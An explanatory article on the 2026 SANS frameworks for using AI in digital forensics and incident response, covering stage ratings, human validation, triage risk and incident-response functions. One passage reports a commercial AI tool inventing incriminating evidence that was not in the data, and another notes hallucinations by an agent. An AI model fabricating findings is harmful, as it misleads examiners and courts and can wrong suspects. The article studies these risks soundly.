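# The SANS AI frameworks for digital forensics and incident response

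## What did SANS publish, and why?

In 2026 the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, published two guides to using artificial intelligence in investigations: the Digital Forensics & AI Investigations Framework and the Incident Response & AI Investigations Framework. Each takes a sequence of tasks that practitioners already follow and marks where AI can help, where it adds risk and where a person has to do the work. SANS planned them as posters with a colour for each level of risk, according to SANS Institute's *RSAC 2026* (2026), its account of the talk that introduced them. Both rest on the principle that AI can speed up an investigation but the human examiner remains the final authority at every phase, as The Hacker News' *Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (2026) explains from SANS's perspective.

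SANS based its forensic guide on the best practices of the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which publishes guidance on handling digital evidence. It based its incident response guide on version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which sorts security work into six functions and is published by NIST, the US standards institute. SANS mapped the guides to these sources itself, so they are a training body's advice, which no laboratory has to follow, rather than standards issued by SWGDE or NIST.

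### Digital forensics and incident response

Digital forensics means recovering and interpreting data from devices and accounts to establish what happened, often for a court. The examiner does this work and answers for the findings. Heather Barnhart, who led the SANS project, gave an example in a podcast episode, Digital Forensics Now's *The AI Investigative Framework Interview with Heather Barnhart* (2026). When she investigated misuse of government computers, she would arrive at a foreign service lounge with forty laptops in it, knowing only that the suspect had been in the room. A quick first pass, called triage, finds the laptop with records of visits to the website in question. The examiner then has to work out what the artifacts on it (traces of activity in data, such as browser history entries) do and do not prove. Concluding that a particular person was at the keyboard is a further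 step, called attribution.

Incident response means detecting, containing and recovering from a cyberattack or other security incident. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), Matt Bromiley, an incident responder and SANS instructor, described an attack that began with a malicious software package inside a trusted environment. Within minutes the attacker went from surveying the network to moving between machines, a step that is usually slow enough to give defenders time to catch up. A responder in that position has to cut off the attacker first and can finish working out what happened later.

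Digital forensics and incident response are usually abbreviated together as DFIR, and SANS teaches them as one curriculum. SANS Institute's *Investigate, Analyze, Respond, and Hunt Proactively, with Confidence* lists ransomware breaches, insider abuse and evidence in criminal cases among the matters it covers. In the field's early years, one person often did both jobs, but as Barnhart's interviewers on the podcast remarked, that is no longer the rule. SANS wrote two guides because courts and opposing experts scrutinize a forensic examiner's work, while responders work under time pressure.

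### Three kinds of software

Investigators use three different kinds of software, and "AI" covers both machine learning and language models, so people can easily misunderstand each other.

A deterministic tool always gives the same output for the same input. One common example computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file or disk. If a copy's hash matches the original's, the examiner can treat the copy as exact. Another tool lists the visits recorded in a web browser's history database. Such tools can mislead, since a program may read a date correctly and still leave a false impression of what happened on that date. But a second examiner can reproduce the error and track it down.

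Forensic products have used older forms of machine learning for years. Developers train these systems on examples so that they can then flag pictures that show a lot of skin, match similar faces, or sort images into categories in new material. The systems usually attach a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the result is to be correct. The Hacker News points out that many examiners who say they do not use AI rely on these features.

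Large language models (LLMs) generate text and may answer the same question differently each time. An examiner can use one to ask about a phone's contents in ordinary English. Barnhart tried this on practice data she had made for a forensics competition. She asked whom the phone's owner communicated with most, and in response to a further question the LLM suggested that she look into a shared Google Drive, which she considered a useful clue. An AI agent is an LLM that runs tools and takes several steps towards a goal on its own. At the SANS workshop *Hands-on Agentic AI for digital forensics and incident response* (2026), held in Melbourne in October, participants directed an agent through a simulated investigation and approved or rejected each finding before it entered the case.

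An agent can call deterministic tools, so the kinds mix in practice. The browser-history program returns the same list every time, but the agent may choose a different program or interpret the list differently from one run to the next. SANS has a research project of this type, Protocol SIFT, and requires that it be formally validated before any use in court.

Both guides cover AI as a tool for investigators. They do not explain how to investigate an AI system that an attacker has compromised or that has itself caused harm, which is a less settled subject. More than 400 people discussed it at a NIST workshop in May 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the resulting report. Ordinary monitoring may miss an attack that works through the instructions given to a model, isolating one computer may not stop a compromised agent that has access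 to many services, and an AI system's varying outputs make an incident hard to reproduce. Separately, chat logs can be evidence much as search histories are, for example if a suspect asked a chatbot how to build a pipe bomb. Barnhart said on the podcast that this was the main courtroom use of AI material she had heard of.

### From a conference talk to two posters

The guides began with a conference keynote. Every year at RSAC, the large security conference in San Francisco formerly called the RSA Conference, SANS instructors give a keynote on the most dangerous new attack techniques. Each speaker has six minutes to present a threat and offer a remedy. For the session of 24 March 2026, Barnhart, who has worked as an examiner for over 24 years, chose the irresponsible use of AI within her own profession. She had never intended to write a framework, but by her own account she had no remedy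 to offer, and her public relations team told her to go through digital forensics step by step and mark where AI was safe.

Her first draft advised against AI almost everywhere. In the interview she recalls a red "AI never" on every box at one point, and at another a mix of "AI optional" and "AI never" with nothing recommended. Colleagues told her that this was "insane" and that people who followed it would fall behind. Others said that incident response needed separate treatment, so she split the document and made the incident response version more permissive. Critics still found her too restrictive, and she recruited other experts. She announced both frameworks on stage in March, so the first draft and the split must predate that talk.

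In the talk, Barnhart supported her argument with a murder case she had worked on, the investigation of Bryan Kohberger, who pleaded guilty in 2025 to killing four University of Idaho students. She told the audience that if she had let AI do that work, he "would have been found innocent because he cleared his digital footprint". Her reasoning is that what mattered was missing from the data, and that AI cannot find what it does not know to look for. She knows the evidence well, but this is a prediction, and she described no test in which an AI system examined the same data. In the podcast, she also mentions a result that points the other way. Her husband, Jared Barnhart, ran AI over a case the two of them had already examined, and it found a screenshot they had both missed.

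According to SANS Institute's account of the talk, she also complained that forensic software vendors are adding AI to their products faster than anyone can validate it, because each wants to be first to market.

The exact day the documents became public is harder to establish. SANS Institute's *The Deep Dive*, an undated write-up of a question session held the morning after the keynote, already describes them as released. The podcast interview, which Barnhart gave at the Techno Security East conference in South Carolina, was out by 10 June, when Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, June 10 2026* (2026) listed it. By 21 July the software company Sleuth Kit Labs had published *SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks*, a comparison with its own approach that sets out the forensic guide's six stages and three ratings and recommends reading the guide. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up,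 September 02 2026* (2026) then reported the release of both frameworks as news.

A SANS press release followed on 7 October and an article in The Hacker News on 15 October. SANS's DFIR Summit that month also had a panel on AI. This publicity came at least weeks, and probably months, after the documents became public. The article is not independent coverage. It refers to SANS as "we", and its link to SANS's page has a tracking tag that includes "Sponsored_Content" and lists "Orders" as the goal and live training events as the product type. Its description of the frameworks may still be accurate, but its praise for them is no better evidence of their quality than an advertisement would be.

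### Authors, status and later phases

SANS Institute's page for the frameworks names Barnhart as the only developer and says the work drew on community collaboration through the DFIR Summit. She is head of faculty at SANS and leads its DFIR curriculum. SANS Technology Institute's *Heather Barnhart* also lists her as dean of faculty at that college, which belongs to SANS. On the podcast, however, she named three main authors for the forensic guide: herself, Ovie Carroll and a colleague whom the machine-made transcript calls "Josh Eckman". This is probably Josh Hickman, a forensic researcher known for publishing practice phone images, though no SANS page confirms it. Barnhart credits him with the idea of assigning a level of risk to each use of AI, so that an organisation knows what it is taking on. Taz Wake, Steve Anson, David Bianco and others at SANS also contributed.

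SANS has a commercial interest in the guides, since it sells training and they assume trained users. In the interview, Barnhart suggested forthcoming SANS courses, at about $200, to anyone who lacks the foundations. She has an interest too, since she still consults for Cellebrite, a maker of forensic software where she worked for almost seven years. She says vendors asked for a place in the framework and she turned them down.

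Barnhart makes modest claims for the forensic guide. "I will never have best practices on AI," she said on the podcast, explaining that she does not use AI in forensic investigations. She uses it to fix Python scripts and speed up daily tasks, which leaves her more time for forensics. The guide's stages come from a best-practice document, but the ratings added to them are suggestions from Barnhart, the lead author, and other experts. Her limited experience with AI in casework could be seen as a weakness, since it gives her little basis for judging where AI performs well. It also means that her colleagues had to persuade a sceptic wherever the guide does recommend AI.

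Her interviewers worried that readers would miss the distinction and treat anything with her name on it as best practice. "They will," she replied, comparing them to students who finish her course, thank her, and say they will keep pressing the report button without looking at the data. She considered retitling the guide to restrict it to experienced forensic examiners, but she did not want to shut out beginners who have a mentor.

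Barnhart described the posters as the first of three planned phases, and called it "dangerous" to hand them out in the hope that readers know what they are doing. The second phase would explain how AI could help or do harm in each task, such as evidence collection. The third would gather good and bad experiences from practitioners. She also said there might be separate advice for police, health care or divorce cases, because the same mistake does more harm in some of these than in others. In September, Forensic Focus reported that a second phase on case types and scenarios was in development. SANS does not appear to have released it by early December 2026, so users still have the ratings without the planned explanations.

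### How many investigators use AI, and how much work is waiting

The guides assume that investigators already use AI, with or without rules. On the podcast, Barnhart described laboratories whose managers have obtained funding for an AI product and order staff to use it. Magnet Forensics surveyed over 360 private-sector professionals and found that 68% now use AI in their investigations, up from 20% in 2024, according to Forensic Focus's *Magnet Forensics Shares The 2026 State Of Enterprise DFIR Report*.

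Magnet Forensics sells forensic software, and the survey sample for its *State of Enterprise DFIR* does not include police. The term "AI" is also ambiguous, because an examiner whose software has used machine learning to sort images for years could answer yes or no when asked about adopting it. Respondents who had not adopted AI gave reasons close to Barnhart's. *State of Enterprise DFIR* lists doubts about the validity of results, along with security, legal questions and the collection of personal data.

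SANS ran its own survey of 536 IT and security professionals, which covered security work in general rather than forensics in particular. Help Net Security reported that 78% actively used AI, up from half the year before. But 63% saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, a much larger share than in the previous year. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times.

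Few independent figures are available. Hargreaves, Breitinger, Dowthwaite and colleagues ran *DFPulse*, an academic survey they describe as the largest of digital forensic practitioners to date, but its 122 responses were collected from March to May 2024, too early to check a figure for 2026. The two commercial surveys reached different groups and both found a steep rise, so the upward trend is probably real. The 68% figure is better treated as a rough estimate for company investigators than as a rate for the whole field.

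Organisations have adopted AI faster than they have made rules for it. SANS Institute's *RSAC 2026 Conference Recap* (2026) summarises a SANS survey of nearly 950 practitioners, managers and personnel staff. The survey found that 21% of organisations had a comprehensive framework for governing AI. On AI security, 54% had a written policy but only 38% offered comprehensive training. These organisations come from more than 20 industries, and probably few of them run a forensic laboratory, but this is the gap SANS says it wants to fill.

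The other source of pressure is the volume of work. Ninety per cent of cases in England and Wales have a digital element, according to the University of Exeter's *"Ineffective" organisation of police digital forensics slowing down investigations*. In February 2026, Barnhart put the backlog there at more than 20,000 devices in TechRadar's *Where to draw the line on AI*. HMICFRS's *Police forces overwhelmed and ineffective when it comes to digital forensics* had earlier reported more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination, not including those already in the system. The two counts may not cover the same things, so they are poor evidence that the backlog has shrunk. Examiners elsewhere also report backlogs. Forensic Focus' *Cellebrite 2026 Industry Trends Survey*, an invitation to take part in Cellebrite's survey, cites an average backlog of three to four weeks and says more than a third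 of respondents lack the time to review the data fully.

Queues like these create demand for tools that promise to sort devices faster, and Barnhart names triage as one of the places where AI can help. But such tools may not shorten the queue. The Exeter researchers studied 35 police forces between 2012 and 2022 and found that a risk assessment tool many of the forces used to prioritise cases had created extra tasks for practitioners and officers and affected the speed of their work. That tool was a scoring matrix, not AI, but The Hacker News reports that many forensic examiners expect AI to add to their work too, because they still have to validate every source file.

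## Where does the digital forensics framework allow AI?

The forensic guide divides an investigation into six stages and rates AI use at each as AI recommended, AI optional or AI never. In mid-2026 it recommended AI for triage and ruled it out for validation, where someone independently confirms a finding. It also ruled AI out for attribution, which can come up at several stages. These ratings come from Barnhart's June interview with Digital Forensics Now and the summary by Sleuth Kit Labs. Both describe an earlier version of the guide, so the current ratings may differ. Neither gives a clear rating for the other four stages.

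| Stage | What the examiner does | Rating in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Works out which devices, accounts and files may hold evidence | Not stated |
| Collection and preservation | Copies the data and protects it from change | Not stated |
| Triage | Decides which devices or data to examine first | AI recommended |
| Examination and analysis | Extracts artifacts and interprets them | Not stated |
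| Validation | Confirms independently that a finding is true | AI never |
| Reporting | Sets out the findings in writing | Not stated |

"AI recommended" is a mild endorsement. When her interviewers described triage as highly recommended, Barnhart said that nothing in the guide is. She meant that AI can help with triage, and she warned that it could cause a lot of work for an organisation without trained people. The interviewers also asked what criteria separate "AI optional" from "AI never". She gave no general test, so a laboratory has no formula for rating a use that the guide does not mention. The closest guidance is her rule about actions that nobody can undo, which matters most when examiners collect evidence.

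SANS based the guide on SWGDE's best practices, which are a collection of documents rather than a single standard. SWGDE's publication list has more than a hundred titles, on subjects from phones to tyre impressions. Two of them, *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection* and *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Examinations*, cover much of the forensic work on computers. Only one title on the list mentions AI, a 2021 overview of trends in video analysis.

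### Identification

The examiner first works out where evidence might be. Under SWGDE's collection guide, the people collecting evidence start by reading the legal authority for the search, because it determines what they may take. At the scene, they look for anything that may store data, including disguised storage and network drives, and for notes containing passwords or recovery keys.

Barnhart would let AI point out connections in data the examiner already has. For example, it might point out that someone plugged a USB drive into a computer, or that a phone synced with a Google Drive account, when the examiner hadn't thought of either. She would not want a model to suggest that a suspect probably keeps a storage device at home when nothing in the data refers to one. An examiner can check the computer's records for the USB drive but has no record to check for a guess about the suspect's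 home.

Her interviewers objected that an LLM might leave out evidence it had not learned to recognise, and she agreed. Such an omission is harder to catch than a false lead, because an examiner who checks for a USB drive the model invented will find no record of it, but nothing prompts anyone to look for a real drive the model failed to mention. AI's suggestions can therefore add to the examiner's own search, but they are a poor substitute for it.

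AI may also point to material the examiner has no legal authority to look at, Barnhart warned. According to SWGDE's examination guide, that authority may be limited to certain dates, types of artifact or search terms. A model may flag a shared drive, for example, when the warrant covers only a month of text messages. The examiner has to check that the lead is real and that the law allows them to follow it.

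### Collection and preservation

Mistakes at this stage can destroy evidence. SWGDE advises collectors to leave a computer off if it is off, but warns that one in standby may only look off. If a computer is running, they may need to capture the contents of its working memory before it loses power. In the laboratory, the examiner connects the original drive through a write blocker, a device or program that allows reading but prevents changes, and then analyses a copy. A written chain of custody records everyone who has had possession of the item.

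The examiner compares hashes to confirm that the copy is exact. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whether the input is one email or a whole disk, and changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different string. In SWGDE's procedure, software computes an acquisition hash while making the copy and a verification hash afterward. Anyone can repeat the calculation years later to see whether the copy has changed. Two different inputs can in principle produce the same hash (a collision), so SWGDE recommends using more than one algorithm.

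Barnhart's interviewers asked why anyone would use an LLM for a process that ordinary software already handles well. She replied that, as she remembered it, "automation" in this part of the guide means the traditional kind. But she added that a trained organisation could potentially automate such work with an LLM, and mentioned a SANS course, aimed mainly at incident response, on building LLMs that run offline. The interviewers did not think this applied to forensics.

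They have the better argument on hashing. The calculation has one right answer, and an LLM would have to call the hashing program to get it reliably. The LLM would then only start the program and report the result, which a simple script does the same way every time. If the LLM reported a mismatch as a match, the examiner might build a case on an altered copy. To catch that error, the examiner would have to run the hashing program again and compare the strings directly, so the LLM would have saved no work.

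Barnhart was firmer about collection itself, saying AI should "absolutely not" go and collect the evidence. This fits a rule she adopted from someone else: "You should not use AI where you can't undo something." SWGDE's collection guide doesn't discuss AI, but it gives several examples of actions that can't be undone. Collecting data from a running machine can alter evidence and even create it. Download links from a cloud provider often expire, so another party may be unable to repeat the download later. An AI agent that runs the wrong command on a live computer may overwrite the data the examiner came for, and checking the agent's work afterward won't recover it.

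The same agent can do much less damage when it works on a copy. If it misreads a file there, the examiner can discard its output and return to the archived original. Barnhart's rule therefore depends on what the AI can change, which may differ within a single stage. Sleuth Kit Labs took a similar approach with its forensic products. Its first AI releases could read case data but not change it, and a later version let AI add only background information and relevance scores, each labelled "[AI]". In TechRadar, Barnhart advised organisations more generally to start with low-risk uses whose outputs they can easily review or reverse.

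### Triage

Barnhart compares triage to finding a thread to pull when an examiner has no idea where to start. AI can search for one quickly if the data exists and an experienced person knows what to ask. She warns that someone might ask a model whether Heather committed the murder and might get yes as the answer. It is better to ask which laptops were used to visit a particular website, because the examiner can look up each visit.

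Barnhart's interviewers asked why triage was not rated more cautiously, since a mistake about where to look could affect the whole case. She answered that AI was useful for finding a starting point, but conceded that it could also leave an examiner chasing false leads. This does not fully answer the question, because the greater danger is that the tool misses the right device.

Take an invented example based on her lounge with 40 laptops. One laptop matters and the other 39 do not. A triage tool flags 90% of relevant machines and 10% of irrelevant ones. The number of laptops it flags will be, on average,

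0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 39 = 4.8

The examiner now has about five laptops to open instead of 40. Each flagged laptop has only about a 19% chance of being the right one (0.9 divided by 4.8), so a flag is weak evidence about its owner. There is also a 10% chance that the tool missed the right laptop, in which case every flagged laptop is irrelevant.

The table compares three ways the examiner could use the flags, assuming that the examiner recognises the right laptop on opening it and then stops.

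| Way of working | Laptops opened, on average | Chance of never finding the right one |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, random order | 20.5 | 0% |
| Flagged laptops only | 3.0 | 10% |
| Flagged laptops first, then the rest | 4.9 | 0% |

Continuing to the unflagged laptops adds about two machines to the search on average and removes the risk of a permanent miss. Nine times out of ten, though, the examiner finds the laptop among the flagged ones and does no extra work. In the tenth case they open about 22 machines, and examiners in a laboratory with a long queue will be tempted to stop early.

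If the examiner does stop early, the later stages won't catch a laptop that the tool missed. The examiner will discover a false alarm by opening the laptop and finding nothing, but a missed laptop produces no finding to check, so even a strict rule that a human must validate every AI finding does not help. The tool only read data, and anyone could have overruled it that afternoon. Once the laptop is returned, however, its owner keeps using it and gradually overwrites the evidence, so nobody can undo the decision to return it.

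Spot checks offer limited protection. If the tool has missed the right laptop and the examiner opens five of the roughly 36 unflagged machines at random, the chance of finding it is about 14%. A laboratory can use such samples to estimate how often its tool misses things over many cases, but they will rarely reveal a miss in the current case. The risk of a miss also grows with the number of relevant machines. If four of the 40 were relevant and the tool's errors were independent, it would miss at least one of them about a third of the time.

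The recommendation is easiest to defend if AI decides only the order of work and the laboratory keeps every device, or a copy of it, until the case no longer needs it. Keeping everything takes storage and time, which triage is meant to save. If a laboratory cannot keep everything, someone who knows how often the tool misses evidence should decide whether to release the machines it did not flag.

A single rating also covers several jobs. Sleuth Kit Labs identifies five kinds of data operation within triage, each of which needs its own checks. A program may convert a file into readable form, add background information or score how relevant an item is, and AI may do only some of these. If AI only scored the laptops, the examiner can check the underlying browser records, but if it also converted the browser database, those records may themselves be wrong. The company regards its approach as complementary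 to SANS's. It points out that the SANS rating classes AI as appropriate for triage but does not specify what an examiner should check afterwards.

### Examination and analysis

SWGDE separates examination from analysis. In examination, the examiner uses tools to recover and extract artifacts, such as by restoring deleted files, opening chat databases and confirming the computer's time zone. In analysis, the examiner interprets those artifacts and applies them to the facts of the investigation. SWGDE expects the results to be replicable and supported by the data. It also warns that automated tools may not process everything relevant, so an analyst should consider what a tool left out and look at it by hand.

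Barnhart wanted to rate this whole stage "AI never", but her two main co-authors objected. They pointed out that some people regard triage as part of examination or analysis, not as a separate stage. A framework that recommended AI for triage but banned it from all examination would give those people contradictory advice. SWGDE's examination guide supports the co-authors' point, since it uses "triage" for an examination carried out on site.

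The co-authors also said that examiners already make some use of the image sorting in their forensic products, even though its results can be completely wrong, and that others try out ideas on an AI model. Barnhart asks friends in the field instead, but she acknowledged that some people have nobody to ask. She advised anyone who works alone to use AI as she does, for everyday tasks rather than forensics.

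She did not say which rating the stage ended up with. It must allow some AI, because her interviewers quoted its requirement that a human validate all AI conclusions. They asked what "all" means in a field that has often accepted checking a sample, but she turned to the dispute with her co-authors without answering. The requirement is clear when a model suggests 50 messages and the examiner reads all 50, but much less clear when software sorts 200,000 pictures. Looking at every picture would remove the reason for using the software, while looking only at those it marked as relevant would leave its misses undiscovered, like the unflagged laptop.

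By September, Barnhart described AI's role in this work more favourably. In her TechRadar article, she says AI can correlate activity across devices and accounts and help to reconstruct timelines that would otherwise take days to piece together. Much of that is analysis under SWGDE's definition. She still opposed blindly trusting AI to reach an investigative conclusion, and compared it to a junior analyst, whom no organisation would allow to make the final decision alone.

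Other practitioners set similar limits on AI. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran a session on AI at the DFRWS digital forensics conference. They considered it useful for finding leads, classifying documents and emails, and helping with coding. They said it should not drive some decisions, such as whether a picture or video depicts a child. Software might reasonably prioritize a picture for review, but in an abuse case, whether it depicts a child can determine whether there was a crime.

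Errors at this stage can look like evidence. A practitioner's blog, Binary Pillager (2026), describes a commercial AI tool that reported damning evidence that was not in the data. When the blogger questioned it, the model replied that it was confused and then listed things that might be on a guilty suspect's computer. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show why a plausible answer is not enough. The blog concludes that examiners should use AI only as an untrusted triage tool, which is close to Barnhart's original position.

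Sleuth Kit Labs describes a less dramatic failure, in which an entry in a challenge on using AI in investigations incorrectly decoded drone data in an unfamiliar file format. AI can greatly speed up this kind of decoding, because an examiner would otherwise have to work out the format by hand. The company got a correct result after giving Claude, the model used, more data. If an examiner had accepted the first result, even a careful analysis of it could have led to wrong conclusions.

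### Validation

SWGDE's examination guide uses "validated" for forensic tools, which it says examiners should update, test and validate before they start. At the SANS stage, a person has to establish independently that the finding itself is true, starting from the file it came from, and AI may not do this for them.

Barnhart refused to produce a guide without this ban. Her main reason is that even single-purpose software can misrepresent data, so someone with experience has to vouch for the result. She also pointed out that a wrong finding may get someone fired or deny a victim justice. Colleagues resisted, and some suggested that agreement between several models might be enough, but she rejected that.

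The ban may exclude useful objections. A model might identify a reason to doubt an examiner's finding, just as AI found the screenshot that both Barnharts had missed. The guide's logic seems to allow this if the examiner treats the model's objection as a new lead, but Barnhart did not discuss the possibility. She did say that she might be proved wrong one day, and that whoever takes over the guide could then remove the rating.

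### Reporting

Here the examiner writes up the findings for people who may never see the data. SWGDE wants the report to be concise and complete, and leaves the details to a separate document. Barnhart's TechRadar article allows AI to organise information and help structure a report. On the podcast, she said she could also imagine using it to pull together material an examiner had already written, but added that she stops reading as soon as she recognises AI prose.

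The SANS Institute is stricter in its research project Protocol SIFT, where the investigator always does the reporting, validation and interpretation. Barnhart did not give the forensic guide's rating for reporting, but she confirmed that examiners following it should document AI's involvement.

Her interviewers worried about the order of work. Examiners traditionally investigate and then write a report, but some laboratories now have AI write the report first and ask the examiner to validate it. Barnhart said her laboratories had never worked that way, apart from sending analysts quick tips in terrorism cases. She has also never let a tool write a forensic report for her. Early in her career, a supervisor asked what one column in her work meant, and she could say only that it came from EnCase, a forensic program. He told her never to do that again.

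Small changes in wording can do serious harm in a forensic report. Suppose an examiner writes that "the suspect's account was logged in at 21:14" and a model shortens this to "the suspect was logged in at 21:14". The new sentence reads better, but it says the suspect was using the account, when the data shows only that the account was logged in. Checking a report that AI has edited therefore means comparing each statement with the finding behind it, because proofreading alone would not catch such a change.

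### The ban on AI attribution

Digital traces usually lead to a device or an account, and connecting them to a person takes further evidence. Under SWGDE's guidance, examiners can look for personal data and activity that suggest who owned or controlled a device. AI may help find such material, but the SANS guide does not let AI conclude from it that a particular person did something.

Barnhart described an arson investigation in which this distinction mattered. A note on a woman's device contained an obituary for her children, and the note's creation date was eight months before the fire. Investigators wanted to argue that she had planned to burn down the house with the children inside. The forensic tools showed the creation date with the text, but someone could have changed the text later. Barnhart was prepared to testify that the original note could have been a grocery list. She expected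 that an AI system would have reported only that the note was created on that date, which she called "true, but not true".

In the interview she stated the ban more broadly, saying that AI must never decide whether someone is guilty or innocent. In a criminal trial the court decides that, and a human examiner normally does not. The ban matters more for narrower questions, such as who wrote the note or who was using the laptop.

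One interviewer asked whether AI could make the attribution anyway if an examiner put a series of questions to a model and every answer pointed to the same person. Barnhart replied that the model still does not get to decide, but she conceded that it could bias the examiner by constantly presenting the same idea. The ban therefore determines who states the conclusion and answers for it, but it cannot guarantee that the person reached it independently. The interviewer suggested treating the suspect's involvement as a hypothesis that further work has to confirm or reject. SWGDE's guide adds a useful safeguard by calling for examiners to tell whoever requested the work about conflicting or exculpatory information.

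When the interviewers asked what should remain off limits however good AI becomes, Barnhart chose attribution. Her case for the ban on AI validation depends partly on how often tools make mistakes, so better tools would weaken it. Her objection to AI attribution is more about responsibility, because someone has to be able to explain the conclusion and answer for it in court, which even a more accurate model could not do.

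### How the type of case changes the risk

The ratings apply to forensic work in general, but the risk varies by case. Barnhart contrasted a homicide case with a lawsuit between two companies. A misdated file might cost a company money in the lawsuit, but it might contribute to a wrongful conviction in the homicide case.

An interviewer suggested that permission to use AI should also depend on experience. A technician who mainly copies drives might be allowed to use it for a few specific tasks, while someone who builds complex timelines could use it more widely. Barnhart thought the guide should spell out what it expects of an expert. She saw a more immediate use for the ratings in laboratories whose managers insist on AI. Staff could point to the stages where they will definitely not use it and try it cautiously in the others.

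The type of case can matter a great deal, as with the 40 laptops. If the question is who visited a forbidden website at work, an employer might accept a 10% chance of missing the right machine in exchange for opening three laptops instead of twenty. If one of those laptops might show where a missing child is, speed matters even more, so the examiner should still start with the flagged machines, but should not return the other 35 without opening them.

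## Why does incident response have a separate framework?

SANS wrote a second guide because responders and examiners can tolerate different mistakes. It argues in The Hacker News that an AI policy written for one group will fail the other. An examiner has to validate every source file behind a finding. Responders have more latitude, because nobody scrutinizes every detail of their work and the organisation needs to know quickly what happened. AI can help them detect an attack and notice activity that a person might overlook.

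Barnhart told Digital Forensics Now that responders are like firefighters and examiners are like fire investigators, a comparison she credits to a colleague, Kevin Ripa, who used it at the 2025 DFIR Summit. Firefighters put the fire out and leave. An investigator then comes to find out how it started, whether it was arson and what it damaged.

The comparison captures the difference in pace but makes a responder's job sound simpler than it is. A firefighter can usually see when a fire is out, whereas a responder who removes malicious software from one computer may leave the attacker with a working password and access to ten others. In NIST's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) therefore treat investigation as part of the response. They warn that a superficial search may let an incident continue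 indefinitely on other machines. Responders can work with less detailed findings than examiners, but if those findings are wrong, the attacker may still have access.

### How fast attacks move

The case for a more permissive guide is based on the speed of attacks. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Models And Cybersecurity Readiness* collects figures from security companies' 2026 reports. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, analysed more than 750 major incidents and found that the fastest attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes. The fastest "breakout time" CrowdStrike saw, meaning the time a criminal takes to move beyond the first compromised machine, was 27 seconds. Both companies sell defences, and both figures describe the quickest attacks they saw rather than typical ones.

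It is hard to prove how much of this speed comes from AI. In the attack Bromiley described to Help Net Security, his team thought the attacker's scripts were probably AI-generated because of their structure and how quickly new versions appeared, but found no proof. In SANS's survey, 45% of organisations had confirmed an AI-enabled attack and another 33% suspected one.

SANS estimates that AI can gain higher privileges on a system and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. It also discusses an attack in which an AI agent issued about 20,000 commands and took four days to go from first reconnaissance to a full parallel attack. Defenders have time to deliberate over four days, but barely enough to read an alert in 27 seconds.

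Speed also matters for only part of incident response. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery often takes weeks or months. Someone writing up the incident three weeks later is not racing an attacker, so urgency is a poor reason to give AI the same freedom for that work.

Others at SANS argue that the speed of attacks calls for much more automation. *Two Words That Changed Cybersecurity* (2026), which announces a SANS competition to build AI agents for incident response, quotes SANS's chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, as saying, "The answer is not faster humans." It also describes a demonstration in which he typed "find evil" into an agent, which analysed a computer's main drive in 14 minutes and 27 seconds. Responders had told him that such work can take a week or longer.

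According to the same announcement, the tool, Protocol SIFT, "hallucinates more than the team would like", meaning it makes statements the data do not support. The demonstration is good evidence of speed, but it doesn't show how much of that week's work the agent did correctly.

### What SANS has said about the guide

SANS describes the Incident Response & AI Investigations Framework only briefly in public. It presents the framework as CSF 2.0 applied to incident response, with guardrails for using AI while maintaining trust, validation and human decision-making. Barnhart called the framework "lighter and friendlier" than her first draft. According to her TechRadar article, both guides encourage organisations to consider how much risk a task carries, how they will review the output and where human oversight should stay mandatory.

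None of these descriptions includes a rating for a specific task, such as isolating a server, or lists what the guide permits under each function. The account of the six functions below therefore comes from NIST, and the uses of AI in the ransomware example are illustrations rather than SANS's recommendations.

### The six functions

CSF 2.0 is voluntary, and its functions cover the following work.

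| Function | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Govern | Sets its security strategy and policy, and decides who has authority |
| Identify | Works out what systems and data it has and what threatens them |
| Protect | Puts safeguards in place, such as backups and limits on access |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks |
| Respond | Takes action on an incident |
| Recover | Restores the systems and services that the incident affected |

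Nelson and colleagues apply these functions to incidents in NIST Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, published in April 2025. It replaced a 2012 guide that treated incident response as a separate cycle, running from preparation to a review afterwards. Incidents were relatively rare then, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. They are now frequent and do far more damage, so the new version makes incident response part of managing security all year round. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover are the response. Staff are supposed to pass on lessons as they learn them instead of saving them for a final meeting.

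The publication also gives each outcome a high, medium or low priority for incident response. Every outcome under Detect, Respond and Recover is high priority, but only a few preparatory outcomes are, including tested backups and an up-to-date response plan.

These priorities indicate how much an outcome matters, not whether AI should help achieve it. Nelson and colleagues say little about AI beyond listing it among the risks that should inform decisions. They also leave out detailed instructions for responders because the details change too often. SANS therefore had to write its own advice on AI, as it did when it added ratings to SWGDE's best practices.

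### A ransomware attack from start to finish

Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. The criminals often copy the files first. Suppose they attack a company that sells machine parts and has 600 office laptops and one server that handles all its orders.

The company's response starts months earlier, under Govern, when managers decide who may disconnect which systems. According to Nelson and colleagues, most incident response policies name the roles that can disconnect or shut down equipment, and senior leaders may keep the decision about critical services. The company could use the same policy to limit AI, for example by letting an AI agent isolate a laptop or a test machine at any hour but requiring a manager's approval to take the order server offline.

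Under Identify, staff list the company's systems and data and rank them by importance. AI could compare the list with network traffic to find unrecorded machines. Errors in the list become more dangerous once AI can act on it. If the order server is still listed as a test machine, an agent that follows the policy exactly could stop the company from taking orders.

Protect includes backups, and the company keeps one copy disconnected from its network so that neither an attacker nor a malfunctioning agent can delete it.

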